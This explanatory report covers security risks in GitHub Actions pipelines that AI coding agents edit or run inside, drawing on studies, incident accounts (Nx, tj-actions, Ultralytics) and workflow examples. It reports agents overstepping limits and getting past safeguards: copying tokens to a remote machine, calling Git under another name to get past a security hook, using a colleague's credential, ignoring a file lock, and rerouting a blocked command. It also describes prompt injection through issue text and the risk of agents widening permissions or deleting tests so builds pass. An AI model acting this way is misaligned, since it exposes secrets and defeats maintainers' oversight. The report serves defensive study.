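# Supply-Chain Risks in CI Pipelines That AI Agents Can Change: Permissions, Unpinned Actions, Secrets and Bypassed Tests

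## What is a CI pipeline, and where does a coding agent enter it?

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of merging code changes often and checking each one automatically. A CI pipeline is the automation that does the checking. When someone changes the code, the pipeline builds the program, runs its tests and reports the result. In many projects it also publishes releases, which is why it is commonly called CI/CD, where CD stands for continuous delivery or deployment. The pipeline needs credentials for this work, it downloads and runs code that strangers wrote, and its result often determines whether a change is merged. Anyone who controls the pipeline can therefore influence what the project's users install, so security researchers treat it as part of the software supply chain.

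AI coding agents are programs in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands until it has finished a task. They now edit the files that define CI pipelines, and they also run as steps inside the pipelines.

Nearly all the evidence about agents and pipelines comes from GitHub Actions, the CI service built into the code-hosting site GitHub. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, looked for changes to the configuration of 24 CI services in pull requests by five coding agents, and 96.77% of the changes found were to GitHub Actions. All the pull requests came from GitHub, so the figure probably overstates GitHub Actions' share of the CI changes agents make elsewhere. GitHub Actions runs 71 million jobs a day, according to a GitHub figure cited by Houwing (2026) in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*. GitLab CI, CircleCI and other rivals have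 close equivalents for most of its parts, under other names.

Some terms come from Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on. A commit is a recorded set of changes, which Git identifies by a long hash (SHA) computed from the commit's contents. A tag is a readable name for one commit, usually a release such as v4.1.7, and people with write access to the repository can move it to a different commit. A branch is a named line of work that moves forward with each new commit, and the primary one is usually called `main`. A fork is a copy of a repository under someone else's account, which that person can change freely. A pull request is a proposal to merge the commits on one branch into another, and the first branch is often in a fork.

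### A short workflow, line by line

In GitHub Actions, a pipeline is written as a workflow, a plain-text configuration file in YAML format stored with the code in the repository's `.github/workflows/` directory. This workflow runs a JavaScript project's tests on every pull request.

```yaml
name: Tests
on:
  pull_request:
    branches: [main]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-24.04
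    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@692973e3d937129bcbf40652eb9f2f61becf3332 # v4.1.7
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
        env:
          SANDBOX_API_KEY: ${{ secrets.SANDBOX_API_KEY }}
```

The lines under `on:` set the trigger, the event that starts the workflow. Here, it is a pull request that targets `main`. Other triggers include a push, a new issue, a comment or a time of day, and GitHub gives the resulting runs very different levels of access.

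GitHub issues each job a temporary credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, which lets the job act on the repository. The `permissions:` lines limit what the token can do. Here, `contents: read` lets the job read the repository's files. GitHub's syntax reference specifies that when a file names any permission, every permission it leaves out is set to none, so this job cannot push a commit, comment on an issue or publish a package. This kind of list, where anything unlisted is refused, is called a permission allowlist.

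The `jobs:` section defines one job, `test`. The `runs-on:` line picks the job's runner, the machine it runs on, which here is a fresh Linux virtual machine supplied by GitHub. A job's steps run in order on the same runner, so one step can pass data to the next, as GitHub notes. A hostile step can therefore also tamper with later steps.

The first step has a `uses:` line, which calls an action, a reusable piece of pipeline code often written by a third party. This one comes from GitHub and copies the repository onto the runner. The string after the `@` is a full commit hash that specifies which version to fetch. GitHub recommends this form, known as pinning, because a hash always refers to the same code. The `# v4.1.7` is only a comment for human readers.

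The two `run:` steps are shell commands. `npm ci` installs the libraries that the project depends on, and `npm test` runs its tests. The test step also receives a secret, a credential that GitHub stores outside the file and supplies at run time. Suppose the secret is a key to a practice copy of a payment service, which the tests call. Only the test step, not the installation step, gets the key in its environment, and a thief who obtained it could reach only the practice service. GitHub tries to blank out secrets that appear in logs but warns that this is not guaranteed.

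If any command fails, the job fails. The result appears on the pull request as a check named `test`, with a tick or a cross. Maintainers can make it a required status check, so that nothing merges into `main` until it passes.

The example is sound, but it doesn't protect against everything. `npm ci` and `npm test` both run library code that the project's maintainers have probably never read. The careful lines limit the damage that a mistake or an attack can do.

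### The agent as author and as worker

A coding agent can write workflow files. For example, a developer might ask it to test the project on a newer version of the language, and the agent might open a pull request that changes a file in `.github/workflows/`. The danger is in what the workflow does when it later runs with the project's credentials. GitHub tells people reviewing the work of its own agent, Copilot, to be especially alert to changes in this directory.

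GitHub lets Copilot push to only one branch and does not let it approve or merge its own pull requests. By default, workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until a person with write access has looked at them and approved the run. Waiting for approval slows down the agent's feedback from the tests, and since March 2026 repository administrators have been able to turn the requirement off. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) presents this option as a trade of some safety for speed.

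A pull request can change a program and the pipeline that tests it at the same time, and then a passing result may mean only that the new code satisfies the new checks. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this a circular verification failure. There are many legitimate reasons to change both together, such as a new feature that needs a new test environment, but the reviewer can't rely on the passing result as usual.

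In the second position, the agent runs inside a workflow. One of the steps starts it, much as `npm test` starts the tests in the example. Software engineers call this an agentic workflow. Anthropic publishes an action that runs its agent, Claude Code, this way. When someone with write access mentions `@claude` in a comment on an issue or pull request, the workflow starts a runner and the agent carries out the request, pushing commits if needed. Maintainers can also give the agent a fixed instruction and run it on a schedule or on any other GitHub event.

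Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that an agent may inherit access to the files on the runner, the token's permissions and any outside credentials that the job holds. Their main example is a simplified version of a workflow from OpenAI's repository for its Codex agent. When someone opens an issue, one job puts the issue's title and text in the agent's prompt and asks for suitable labels, and a second job applies the labels the agent returns. Whoever writes the issue is therefore writing part of the agent's instructions, and a later script acts on the agent's reply, even though the task looks harmless.

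Some agents both change the pipeline and run inside it. Copilot writes pull requests that change workflow files, as Ghaleb's data show, and it does its own work in GitHub Actions workflows, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. A Claude Code step that pushes commits can also change workflow files if its credentials allow it.

A reviewer can read a workflow file that an agent proposes before it enters `main`. But an agent working inside a job may have used the job's credentials before anyone reviews what it did, so most of the protection has to come from how maintainers configured the job beforehand.

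### Where the harm comes from

An outsider may steer the agent through text it reads. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can open issues, submit pull requests or post comments, but cannot alter workflow files, settings or secrets. In a technique called prompt injection, the attacker phrases this text so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Older attacks on pipelines also used issue titles and branch names, but they depended on text that a shell would execute as a command, whereas ordinary sentences can be enough to steer an agent. The attacker can then use the workflow's permissions through the agent, so the damage depends heavily on how broad those permissions are.

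The harm can also come from third-party code that the pipeline runs. In March 2026, attackers compromised the official action of Xygeni, a security company, by tampering with a version tag. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, report that repositories that referred to the action as `@v5` then ran code that gave the attackers access to their runners. Such an attack requires neither an agent nor a change to the victims' workflow files. Agents are relevant because they write `uses:` lines, each of which is a decision to trust a particular version of someone else's code.

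An agent can also make a bad change without any attacker involved, while trying to be useful. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call this overeagerness and distinguish it from sabotage, where a model works towards goals that differ from the user's. They take their examples from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's behaviour and safety tests. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job alive, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. In another, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 called Git under another name to get round a security hook that blocked Git commands.

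Lim and Neo also measured the tendency. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second model play the user from there and lead three recent models into tempting situations. In one of these, the agent has to push its work and open a pull request, but GitHub rejects its credential and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. The models gave in to temptation in between 1 and 6 of every 100 sessions. Overall the behaviour was mild, and about seven in ten of all continuations got the lowest possible score for overeagerness. More worryingly, the models also bypassed a system lock that protected a file from changes. Two of them stopped entirely when the project's written instructions expressly prohibited this, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 carried on.

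None of these situations involved a workflow file, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents damage pipelines. The resemblance is still worth taking seriously, because agents meet similar obstacles in CI, such as a failing check or a missing permission. An overeager agent could finish its task by deleting the check or widening the permission.

A bad line in the workflow file has the same effect whether it came from an attacker or from an agent trying to be helpful, but preventing it takes different measures in each case. Keeping untrusted text away from the agent doesn't stop a hijacked action. Pinning every action can help with that, but it won't stop an agent from removing a test on its own initiative.

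### Four weaknesses that compound

Four faults turn these events into serious damage: broad permissions, exposed secrets, unpinned actions and bypassed tests. Each is easy to introduce into the example workflow.

Deleting the `permissions:` lines makes the token fall back on the repository's default. GitHub made that default read-only in February 2023, but Houwing notes that the change applied only to new organisations and repositories, so an older project may still give every job a token that can write. Moving the secret from the test step to the job level gives it to every step, including the one that installs other people's libraries. Replacing the commit hash with `@v4` allows the code behind that line to change without any change to the file. Adding a condition that is never true makes GitHub skip the job. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success"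 and does not block merging, even when the check is required.

Each of these might do little harm on its own. A hijacked action in a job with a read-only token and no secrets can copy the source code and falsify the test result, but it can't publish a release. If the same job has a writable token and a publishing key, the action probably can. According to GitHub's security guidance, a single compromised action could reach every secret configured on the repository and may be able to use the token to write to it. Bypassing tests then removes one of the few checks that might have caught the resulting commit. An agent that loosens a permission to get past an error may cause no immediate damage but make a later attack worse.

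The damage can also spread to other projects. In March 2025 attackers compromised an action called `reviewdog/action-setup`. According to Houwing, this most likely exposed a token belonging to the bot account of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a very popular action. Attackers altered that action's code, and Fares and colleagues put the number of workflows compromised as a result in the tens of thousands, none of which had pinned the action.

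## How often do agents edit pipelines or run inside them, and with what safeguards?

Agents change CI files in about one in fourteen of their pull requests, according to Ghaleb's study of AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. The study covered 33,596 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, all in repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. The agents changed at least one CI file in 2,383 of them.

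CI files made up 7,817 of the 711,923 file changes by agents, or about 1.1%, a much smaller share than when counted by pull request. Ghaleb's abstract gives 3.25% for CI files, but that figure covers every YAML file, including those used for other kinds of configuration. The pull-request figure is more useful for security, because changing a single line in one workflow file can be enough to do damage. Agents' YAML changes were also spread very unevenly across projects. In 47% of the projects where agents changed YAML files, they did so in only one pull request, while ten projects accounted for a third of all the YAML changes.

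The sample probably misses many agents. AIDev labels a pull request as an agent's work mainly by the account that opened it or by a signature, but developers also submit agents' work under their own names. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, searched for this hidden work in 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure as code, the files that set up servers, networks and access rights automatically. After removing conventional bots, they found traces of an agent, such as a commit that listed one as co-author, in 12.3% of the pull requests that seemed to come from people. That implies more than two hidden contributions for every one that an agent openly signed. The study covers tools such as Terraform rather than workflow files, so the ratio may not apply exactly to pipelines.

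### What merge rates and passing builds can tell

Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed CI files and 71.80% of those that didn't. Codex may account for part of this small gap. It had the highest merge rates and changed YAML least often, so it raises the average for pull requests without CI changes.

The pattern differs by agent. Maintainers merged 63.37% of Devin's pull requests with CI changes and 52.52% of its others. For Codex, the rates were 77.01% with CI changes and 82.89% without. Claude Code and Cursor showed no significant difference. Copilot had the widest gap, which Ghaleb reports as 15.63 percentage points in the text and 17.75 in a table. The underlying rates, 58.67% and 40.92%, match the table.

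*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) likewise reports that maintainers accept agents' build and CI work more often than their features and bug fixes. It sorted pull requests by purpose, while Ghaleb sorted them by the files they touched. A large new feature that also alters a workflow would therefore count as a CI change only in Ghaleb's data.

Merge rates are a poor guide to quality. Barrak and colleagues found that maintainers merged 87.4% of the hidden agent contributions and 78.9% of the human ones overall, but within the same repositories, maintainers merged agents' work 4.0 percentage points less often than human work. Agents' work was evidently more common in projects that merge most of what they receive. Ghaleb did not compare pull requests within repositories, so a similar effect could be present in those figures.

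Ghaleb also checked whether builds passed in 99,930 workflow runs. The success rate was 75.59% for pull requests that changed GitHub Actions files and 74.87% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The rates for individual agents depend heavily on which runs a researcher counts. Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, but ranked the agents very differently.

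| Agent | Ghaleb: no CI change | Ghaleb: CI change | Shah and colleagues: all changes | Runs in Shah and colleagues' sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 81.3% | 83.2% | 77.4% | 43,852 |
| Cursor | 79.1% | 83.1% | 72.4% | 3,031 |
| Claude Code | 72.4% | 78.4% | 64.9% | 37 |
| Copilot | 68.8% | 74.8% | 93.3% | 14,179 |
| Codex | 64.1% | 64.0% | 94.4% | 180 |

Codex ranks last in one study and first in the other. Ghaleb's outcomes included cancelled runs, whereas Shah and colleagues kept only agent-triggered runs that succeeded or failed, which left just 180 for Codex and 37 for Claude Code. Copilot's builds are also a selected group, because by default GitHub doesn't run them until a person approves. Both studies describe agents from 2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

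Even a perfect success rate would not show whether the changes were safe. A build passes when its commands finish without an error, and the same commands still run after an agent has widened a permission, unpinned an action or exposed a secret. Unsafe changes may even raise the success rate, because giving a job more permissions than it needs prevents failures from missing ones, and deleting a failing test turns a failure into a pass.

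Copilot, Cursor and Devin all had significantly higher success rates when they changed CI files. Ghaleb suggests that agents may have written or tested these changes more carefully, or that the changes were simpler. Looser checks would also raise success rates, and the data can't show which explanation is right. The runs also don't necessarily test the file that changed. For example, a workflow that publishes releases may run only when someone makes a release, so an agent can edit it and still get passing results from other workflows.

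That leaves human review, which is less reliable for agents' work than for people's. Soualhi and Suleiman studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from AIDev and from MOSAIC-3M, a dataset that also includes pull requests by people. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure, compared with 3.3% of people's. More than 70% of the agents' combined changes touched CI files.

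In matched samples from MOSAIC-3M, someone other than the author formally reviewed 73.4% of people's merged changes but only 36.2% of agents'. In AIDev, the figure for agents was 53.1%. Between 43% and 56% of agents' merged changes had no outside comment or review, and these were typically merged within about half an hour.

Soualhi and Suleiman also compared contributors with no formal tie to the project, across all kinds of pull request, and found that 82.7% of people's pull requests got an outside review, against 63.6% of agents'. One innocent explanation, that project owners are merging work they asked their own agents to do, therefore seems not to explain the whole gap.

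Combined changes also took longer to merge in AIDev. Soualhi and Suleiman matched 687 of them with code-only changes of similar size by the same agent. The median time to merge was 16.60 hours for the combined changes and 3.47 hours for the code-only changes. The median difference within pairs was 0.84 hours, so the gap between the two medians overstates the typical delay. The 80 pairs from MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay.

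The study includes only merged pull requests, so it can't show how many bad changes reviewers rejected. It also counts a change as unreviewed if someone read it carefully and merged it without commenting. AIDev lacked records of changed files for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests.

### How many agents run inside pipelines

Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, provide the best estimate of how common agentic workflows are, because they chose repositories regardless of whether the projects used agents. They started with 196,938 repositories with at least 300 commits and some activity in the past year, and searched the history of their workflow files for dedicated actions such as Anthropic's, shell commands that start an agent, and the setup file that prepares a runner for Copilot. They also looked for files generated by GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw), a tool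 that turns a plain-language task description into a workflow.

About 3% of the repositories had used an agent in a workflow at some point. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old, so newer projects are adopting agents much faster. In early October 2026, the researchers counted 9,265 current agentic workflows. About a tenth of these were Copilot setup files, which configure the agent but don't start it.

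Most of the agents review code (38.4%) or sort incoming issues (34.4%), and only 5.7% of the workflows have an agent implement changes. Some agents help maintain the pipeline itself. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes gh-aw workflows in the repository of Microsoft's .NET runtime. One agent investigates CI failures every 12 hours and another attempts repairs. A third proposes edits to the other agents' instructions, and people review these edits before they take effect.

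Projects increasingly start agents without dedicated actions, which fell from 73.9% of new agentic workflows in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, gh-aw grew from 0.4% to 26.6% and direct shell commands from 7.3% to 27.6%. A security team that searches only for well-known actions will miss a growing share of the agents in its pipelines.

Ogenrwot and colleagues checked 576 matches by hand. They confirmed 96.1% of the matches for dedicated actions and 98.8% for gh-aw, but only 81.9% for shell commands, some of which just installed an agent. Their method missed agents in 11 of 200 unflagged workflows that contained words like "agent". It can also miss agents inside composite actions (actions made of several steps) or in workflows stored in another repository.

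Direct searches of GitHub give much larger totals. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's action in September 2026, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's. Wang and colleagues earlier collected 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted actions. These searches show that agentic workflows are numerous, but not what share of projects has one.

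The counts for gh-aw alone differ even more. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 25,014 gh-aw workflows in 5,051 repositories, including forks. The .NET study, which shares several authors with *GH-AWTrace*, had found 4,533 in 1,528 repositories. Only 365 of those 1,528 repositories had at least ten stars. Many of these workflows are therefore in small or little-known projects, which GHAgentCI's minimum of 300 commits tends to exclude.

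Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 44% of repositories with agentic workflows lose all the detected ones within a year. Some removals are clustered in a few organisations, including 33 repositories belonging to the infrastructure company Pulumi. A project that moves its agent into a shared workflow elsewhere would also appear to have stopped using it.

### Which safeguards the workflow files declare

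Ogenrwot and colleagues looked for three safeguards in the current workflow files: limits on who can start the agent, an explicit list of token permissions, and actions pinned to a commit hash. Workflows that start when someone opens an issue or posts a comment need these most, because almost anyone can do either on a public repository. Of these workflows, 85% limit who can start them, but only 19% declare token permissions, and only 24% of the dedicated actions in them are pinned. Maintainers seem to understand the risk of strangers instructing an agent much better than the risk of giving the agent too much access.

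The other 81% don't necessarily have broad permissions, since the repository's default may well be read-only. Administrators have been able to choose a read-only default since 2021, and pull requests from public forks get a read-only token whatever the default is (GitHub, 2021). Ogenrwot and colleagues also don't specify whether they count permissions declared for a single job or only those declared for the whole file.

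Settings outside the workflow file can also restrict an agent, so the file's permissions alone don't always show what the agent can do. Khelifi and colleagues describe an agent in Microsoft's `azure-dev` repository that tried to open a pull request in August 2026. The repository's settings blocked this, so the workflow saved the changes on a branch and opened an issue for a maintainer to handle.

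Declared permissions aren't always narrow either. They may include write access, and they limit only the GITHUB_TOKEN, which may not be the credential the agent uses. According to Anthropic's documentation, its action works by default through the Claude GitHub App, which has its own permission to write to the repository's contents, issues and pull requests. An agent in a workflow with a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN may therefore still be able to push commits.

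Limits on who can start an agent may also not appear in the workflow file. On issue and pull request events, Anthropic's action itself checks that the person who triggered the run has write access, unless the maintainers make an exception. Copilot's automations ignore events from people without write access by default, according to GitHub. However, Wang and colleagues found an explicit control over who can call the action in only 21 of 1,033 actions listed or described as AI-assisted. Nearly a third of the 1,033 turned out not to use a language model.

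Limits on who could start the agent were weaker in workflows with the `pull_request_target` trigger. They may matter most there, because this trigger can give a workflow access to secrets even when the pull request comes from a stranger's fork. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 such workflows, and only 55% of them had these limits. Workflows with this trigger are rare, but some run very often. Khelifi and colleagues collected logs from 6,040 gh-aw workflows over 90 days in mid-2026, and the 59 with this trigger produced 13% of the logs. Scheduled workflows made up 79% of the total and produced 45% of the logs.

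Some maintainers also write safeguards into the agent's instructions. In their earlier study, Khelifi and colleagues read the instructions in 288 gh-aw files and found a safety rule in 25.0%. Only 9.4% told the agent how to treat instructions from untrusted sources. These figures understate the actual level of protection because the researchers did not count the technical settings at the top of each file, where permissions and network limits go. A written rule works only if the model follows it, whereas GitHub enforces a token's permissions whatever the model does.

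Ogenrwot and colleagues examined 1,120 gh-aw source files. Of these, 50.8% set a custom network policy and 2.7% explicitly configured a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent. Files without these settings may rely on the tool's defaults.

The logs in GH-AWTrace include examples of safeguards restricting agents. In one run, a policy withheld an issue's text from the agent assigned to sort it, and the agent reported that it couldn't do the task. In another, from Microsoft's PowerToys project, a rule blocked the command an agent had chosen to publish its summary of an issue. The agent wrote "Let me use a different approach" and published the summary another way. This did no harm because publishing the summary was the agent's assigned task, but the rule had blocked only one way of doing it.

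## What can a workflow's credentials do, and how do they become too broad?

A GITHUB_TOKEN's permissions determine whether it can only read a repository's files or also push commits, publish releases and start other workflows. GitHub divides these permissions into scopes, such as `contents`, `issues` and `packages`, and a job can have write, read or no access to each. Some scopes are coarse. A job needs `contents: write` to publish a release, but the same permission lets it push commits to any branch without further protection. GitHub also keeps adding scopes, such as one in 2026 for reading Dependabot alerts, which warn maintainers about vulnerable libraries.

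### How GitHub calculates a job's permissions

GitHub calculates the token's permissions separately for each job. It says the calculation starts from the default for the enterprise, organisation or repository. Administrators choose between two defaults. The permissive one gives the token write access to nearly every scope. According to the table in *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, the restricted one only lets it read the repository's contents, packages and metadata (basic facts such as its name). If administrators choose the restricted default for an organisation, it applies to every repository in it.

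A `permissions:` block at the top of a workflow file replaces the default permissions for every job in the file. A job can also have its own block, which replaces the top-level one for that job. The job then has no access to any scope its own block leaves out, even if the top-level block grants it, except that it can always read metadata.

Finally, if an ordinary pull request from a fork started the workflow, GitHub reduces any write access to read access. Administrators can turn off this safeguard with a setting that GitHub describes as sending write tokens to workflows from pull requests.

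The following workflow tests every change to `main` and publishes a release when someone pushes a version tag. Only the release job can write.

```yaml
name: Test and release
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
    tags: ["v*"]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-24.04
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@692973e3d937129bcbf40652eb9f2f61becf3332 # v4.1.7
      - run: npm ci
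      - run: npm test
  release:
    needs: test
    if: startsWith(github.ref, 'refs/tags/v')
    runs-on: ubuntu-24.04
    permissions:
      contents: write
    steps:
      - run: gh release create "$GITHUB_REF_NAME" --repo "$GITHUB_REPOSITORY" --generate-notes
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
```

The `needs:` line makes the release job wait until the tests pass, and the `if:` line makes it run only for version tags. Because the file declares its permissions, the repository's default doesn't affect either job's access.

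| | `contents` | `packages` | `issues` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive default | write | write | write |
| Restricted default | read | read | none |
| `test` job | read | none | none |
| `release` job | write | none | none |

The test job runs third-party library code, while the release job runs a single command from GitHub's command-line tool. If a maintainer moved `contents: write` to the top of the file, releases would still work, but the test job would also be able to write to the repository. This version of `actions/checkout` leaves the token on the runner by default, where later commands can use it, so a malicious library could push commits.

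Suppose a developer asks an agent to make the release job comment on every issue the release fixes. The job fails because it has no access to issues. The usual error message, "Resource not accessible by integration", doesn't show which scope is missing. The narrow fix is to add `issues: write` to the release job's block. The agent could also write `permissions: write-all`, which grants write access to every scope. Either change fixes the error, and the test results look the same.

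The restricted default doesn't prevent this, because it applies only where a workflow file names no permissions, and anyone who can change the file can grant the token more. Organisation owners can stop individual repositories from choosing the permissive default, but a workflow file can still grant write access in its `permissions:` block. Keeping the token's permissions narrow therefore depends on reviewing the workflow file.

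### Old defaults in new repositories

When GitHub launched Actions, every workflow got a token that could write to almost everything in the repository. Maintainers had no `permissions:` key to limit that access until 2021. Houwing describes how GitHub then tightened the defaults step by step, usually without changing them for existing projects. In 2022, GitHub added a setting that stops workflows from approving pull requests, but left approval allowed by default so that existing workflows would not break. In February 2023, it made the token read-only by default, but the owners of existing organisations and repositories had to opt in.

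Even a new repository may not have the new default, because a repository created in an organisation inherits the organisation's setting, according to GitHub's documentation. If the organisation dates from 2019 and nobody has changed the setting, workflows in a repository created there today still get a token with write access.

A missing `permissions:` block is hard to judge in review because the same file can be fairly safe in one repository and dangerous in another, depending on a setting that doesn't appear in the pull request. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 19% of agentic workflows that outsiders can easily start declare permissions, so most of them have this problem. An agent could give a workflow write access just by copying it unchanged from a newer project to an older one. An explicit block at the top of each file removes the uncertainty.

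### Whose code runs with the repository's credentials

The trigger also affects whose code a job runs and which credentials the job receives. When a stranger opens a pull request from a fork, the ordinary `pull_request` trigger runs their code, including their version of the workflow file. GitHub limits the risk by withholding secrets and making the token read-only.

Under those limits, a workflow can't label or comment on the pull request, so GitHub added the `pull_request_target` trigger in 2020. It runs the repository's own version of the workflow file, with access to secrets and a token that has write access. According to Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026), the trigger is based on the assumption that the workflow handles trusted code from the repository and untrusted information about the pull request. A workflow that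 adds a label based on which files changed fits that assumption.

| What starts the workflow | Workflow file used | Token | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | the pull request's version | read-only | none |
| `pull_request` from a branch of the same repository | the pull request's version | can have write access | available |
| `pull_request_target` | the default branch's version | can have write access | available |

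The middle row often applies to coding agents. An agent with write access usually pushes to a branch of the repository, not to a fork, and GitHub treats that branch as trusted. If the agent has changed a workflow file there, the new version may run with the project's secrets as soon as the pull request opens, before anyone has reviewed it. The approval step for Copilot's changes guards against this, unless administrators have turned it off.

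A `pull_request_target` workflow becomes dangerous when it downloads code from a stranger's fork and runs it. GitHub's security researchers described this mistake in 2021 and called it a "pwn request". Maintainers may do this for an understandable reason, such as a test that needs a secret. They may also not realise they are running the code, because installing a project's libraries or building it can execute scripts that the pull request changed.

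Datadog Security Labs recommend avoiding the trigger where possible and otherwise using it only for passive data. They also suggest making the workflow wait until someone with write access labels the pull request. They call this method "not foolproof", and one weakness is that the contributor may push different code after a maintainer adds the label.

Other triggers carry similar risks. Two security developers at the Python Software Foundation warned in November 2026 that a handful of them let strangers start workflows that may have access to secrets (Slashdot, *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'*, 2026). A workflow that starts when someone opens an issue or posts a comment runs from the default branch and can access the repository's secrets. An agent that sorts incoming issues therefore has the same level of trust as a `pull_request_target` workflow.

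A job with a read-only token and no secrets can still do harm. GitHub Actions has a cache where one run can store files, such as downloaded libraries, for later runs to reuse. According to Houwing, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed in 2024 that a workflow with these limits could put malicious files in the cache to attack the workflow that publishes releases.

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, through a branch name that a workflow inserted into a shell command. They then poisoned the cache, and the project's release workflow restored the poisoned files and built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

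In June 2026, GitHub responded by making the cache read-only for less trusted triggers (GitHub, 2026). Later that year, it announced `cache-mode`, a separate setting that lets maintainers limit cache access for a whole workflow or a single job.

### The Nx compromise of August 2025

The compromise of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects, shows how a trigger, a token and a publishing secret can combine in an attack. According to the Nx maintainers, the attacker got in through a workflow that checked pull request titles. The workflow inserted each title into a shell command, so a title could contain code that the shell would run. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, and its token had write access. With the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, an outsider would have gained little from running code this way.

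The maintainers had already removed the faulty workflow from the main branch, but a copy remained on an old branch. At that time, GitHub took the workflow file from whichever branch a pull request targeted, so the attacker targeted the old branch.

The injected command used the token to start the project's publishing workflow and make it run the attacker's code. That workflow had access to the token for publishing Nx on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and the attacker's code sent the npm token to an outside server. On 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of Nx.

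When a computer installed one of these versions, a script collected passwords, keys and access tokens and posted them in public repositories under the victim's GitHub account. The script also tried to use AI coding agents on the victim's machine to help find them.

A narrow `permissions:` block would probably have stopped the attack at the first workflow, even with the flawed command still in place. A token needs write access to the `actions` scope to start another workflow, and checking a title doesn't require that access. The attacker could still have run commands in the first workflow, but could not have used its token to reach the publishing secret.

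Later that year, GitHub changed `pull_request_target` so that its workflow file always comes from the default branch (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). Attackers can no longer use this trigger to run a vulnerable workflow from an old branch, so maintainers who fix the workflow on the default branch don't have to find and update every old copy.

### Blocking the dangerous pattern by default

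In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, which blocks fetching code from a fork's pull request when the trigger is `pull_request_target`. It also blocks this under `workflow_run`, a trigger that starts one workflow after another has run, if a pull request event started the earlier workflow. The job fails instead of running the fork's code with the repository's credentials.

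GitHub also added the refusal to older supported versions on 20 July, four days later than planned. Workflows that refer to a major version, such as `actions/checkout@v4`, got the protection automatically, but those that name a minor or patch version or are pinned to a commit hash did not. Version 1 didn't get the change, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

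Projects that had pinned the action as GitHub advises therefore had to upgrade it themselves. The example above is pinned to v4.1.7, so it still has the old behaviour. This is harmless there because the workflow runs only on pushes, but if an agent copied the line into a `pull_request_target` workflow, that workflow would lack the protection.

The refusal covers only the most common form of the mistake. A workflow can still download a fork's code with a Git command, and GitHub doesn't block the checkout in workflows triggered by a comment or the checkout of an unrelated third-party repository. The new version also wouldn't have prevented the first step of the Nx attack, which relied on a title rather than downloaded code.

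Maintainers can switch off the refusal by adding the input `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` to the checkout step, a name GitHub chose so that reviewers and scanners would notice it. An agent repairing a failed job might well find this option, since it is the shortest way to make the checkout work again. A reviewer who sees it in a pull request should ask why the workflow needs the stranger's code and the repository's credentials in the same job. Maintainers can often test the code in a `pull_request` workflow without secrets and post the result from a separate workflow that never runs the code.

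GitHub has since decided to block `pull_request_target` events in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows them (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). GitHub moved the start date from 2 November to 2 December 2026, with two trial periods of two hours each in November. During the trials, affected workflows failed with an error message so that maintainers could find them before the block began.

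Maintainers who depend on the trigger can allow it for particular workflow files. The rule doesn't apply to private or internal repositories, or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. It also doesn't cover agents that start from issues and comments.

### Credentials that the permissions block does not limit

A narrow allowlist in a workflow's `permissions:` block protects a repository only if the agent has no other credential. The block limits only the GITHUB_TOKEN, which stops working when the job ends, and has no effect on a credential that someone created elsewhere and passed to the job as a secret.

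One such credential is a personal access token (PAT), which a user creates in their account settings and which acts in that user's name. The user chooses what it can do when creating it. A classic PAT with the broad `repo` scope can write to every repository its owner can write to. A newer fine-grained PAT lets the owner choose particular repositories and permissions. Either kind may remain valid long after the job ends.

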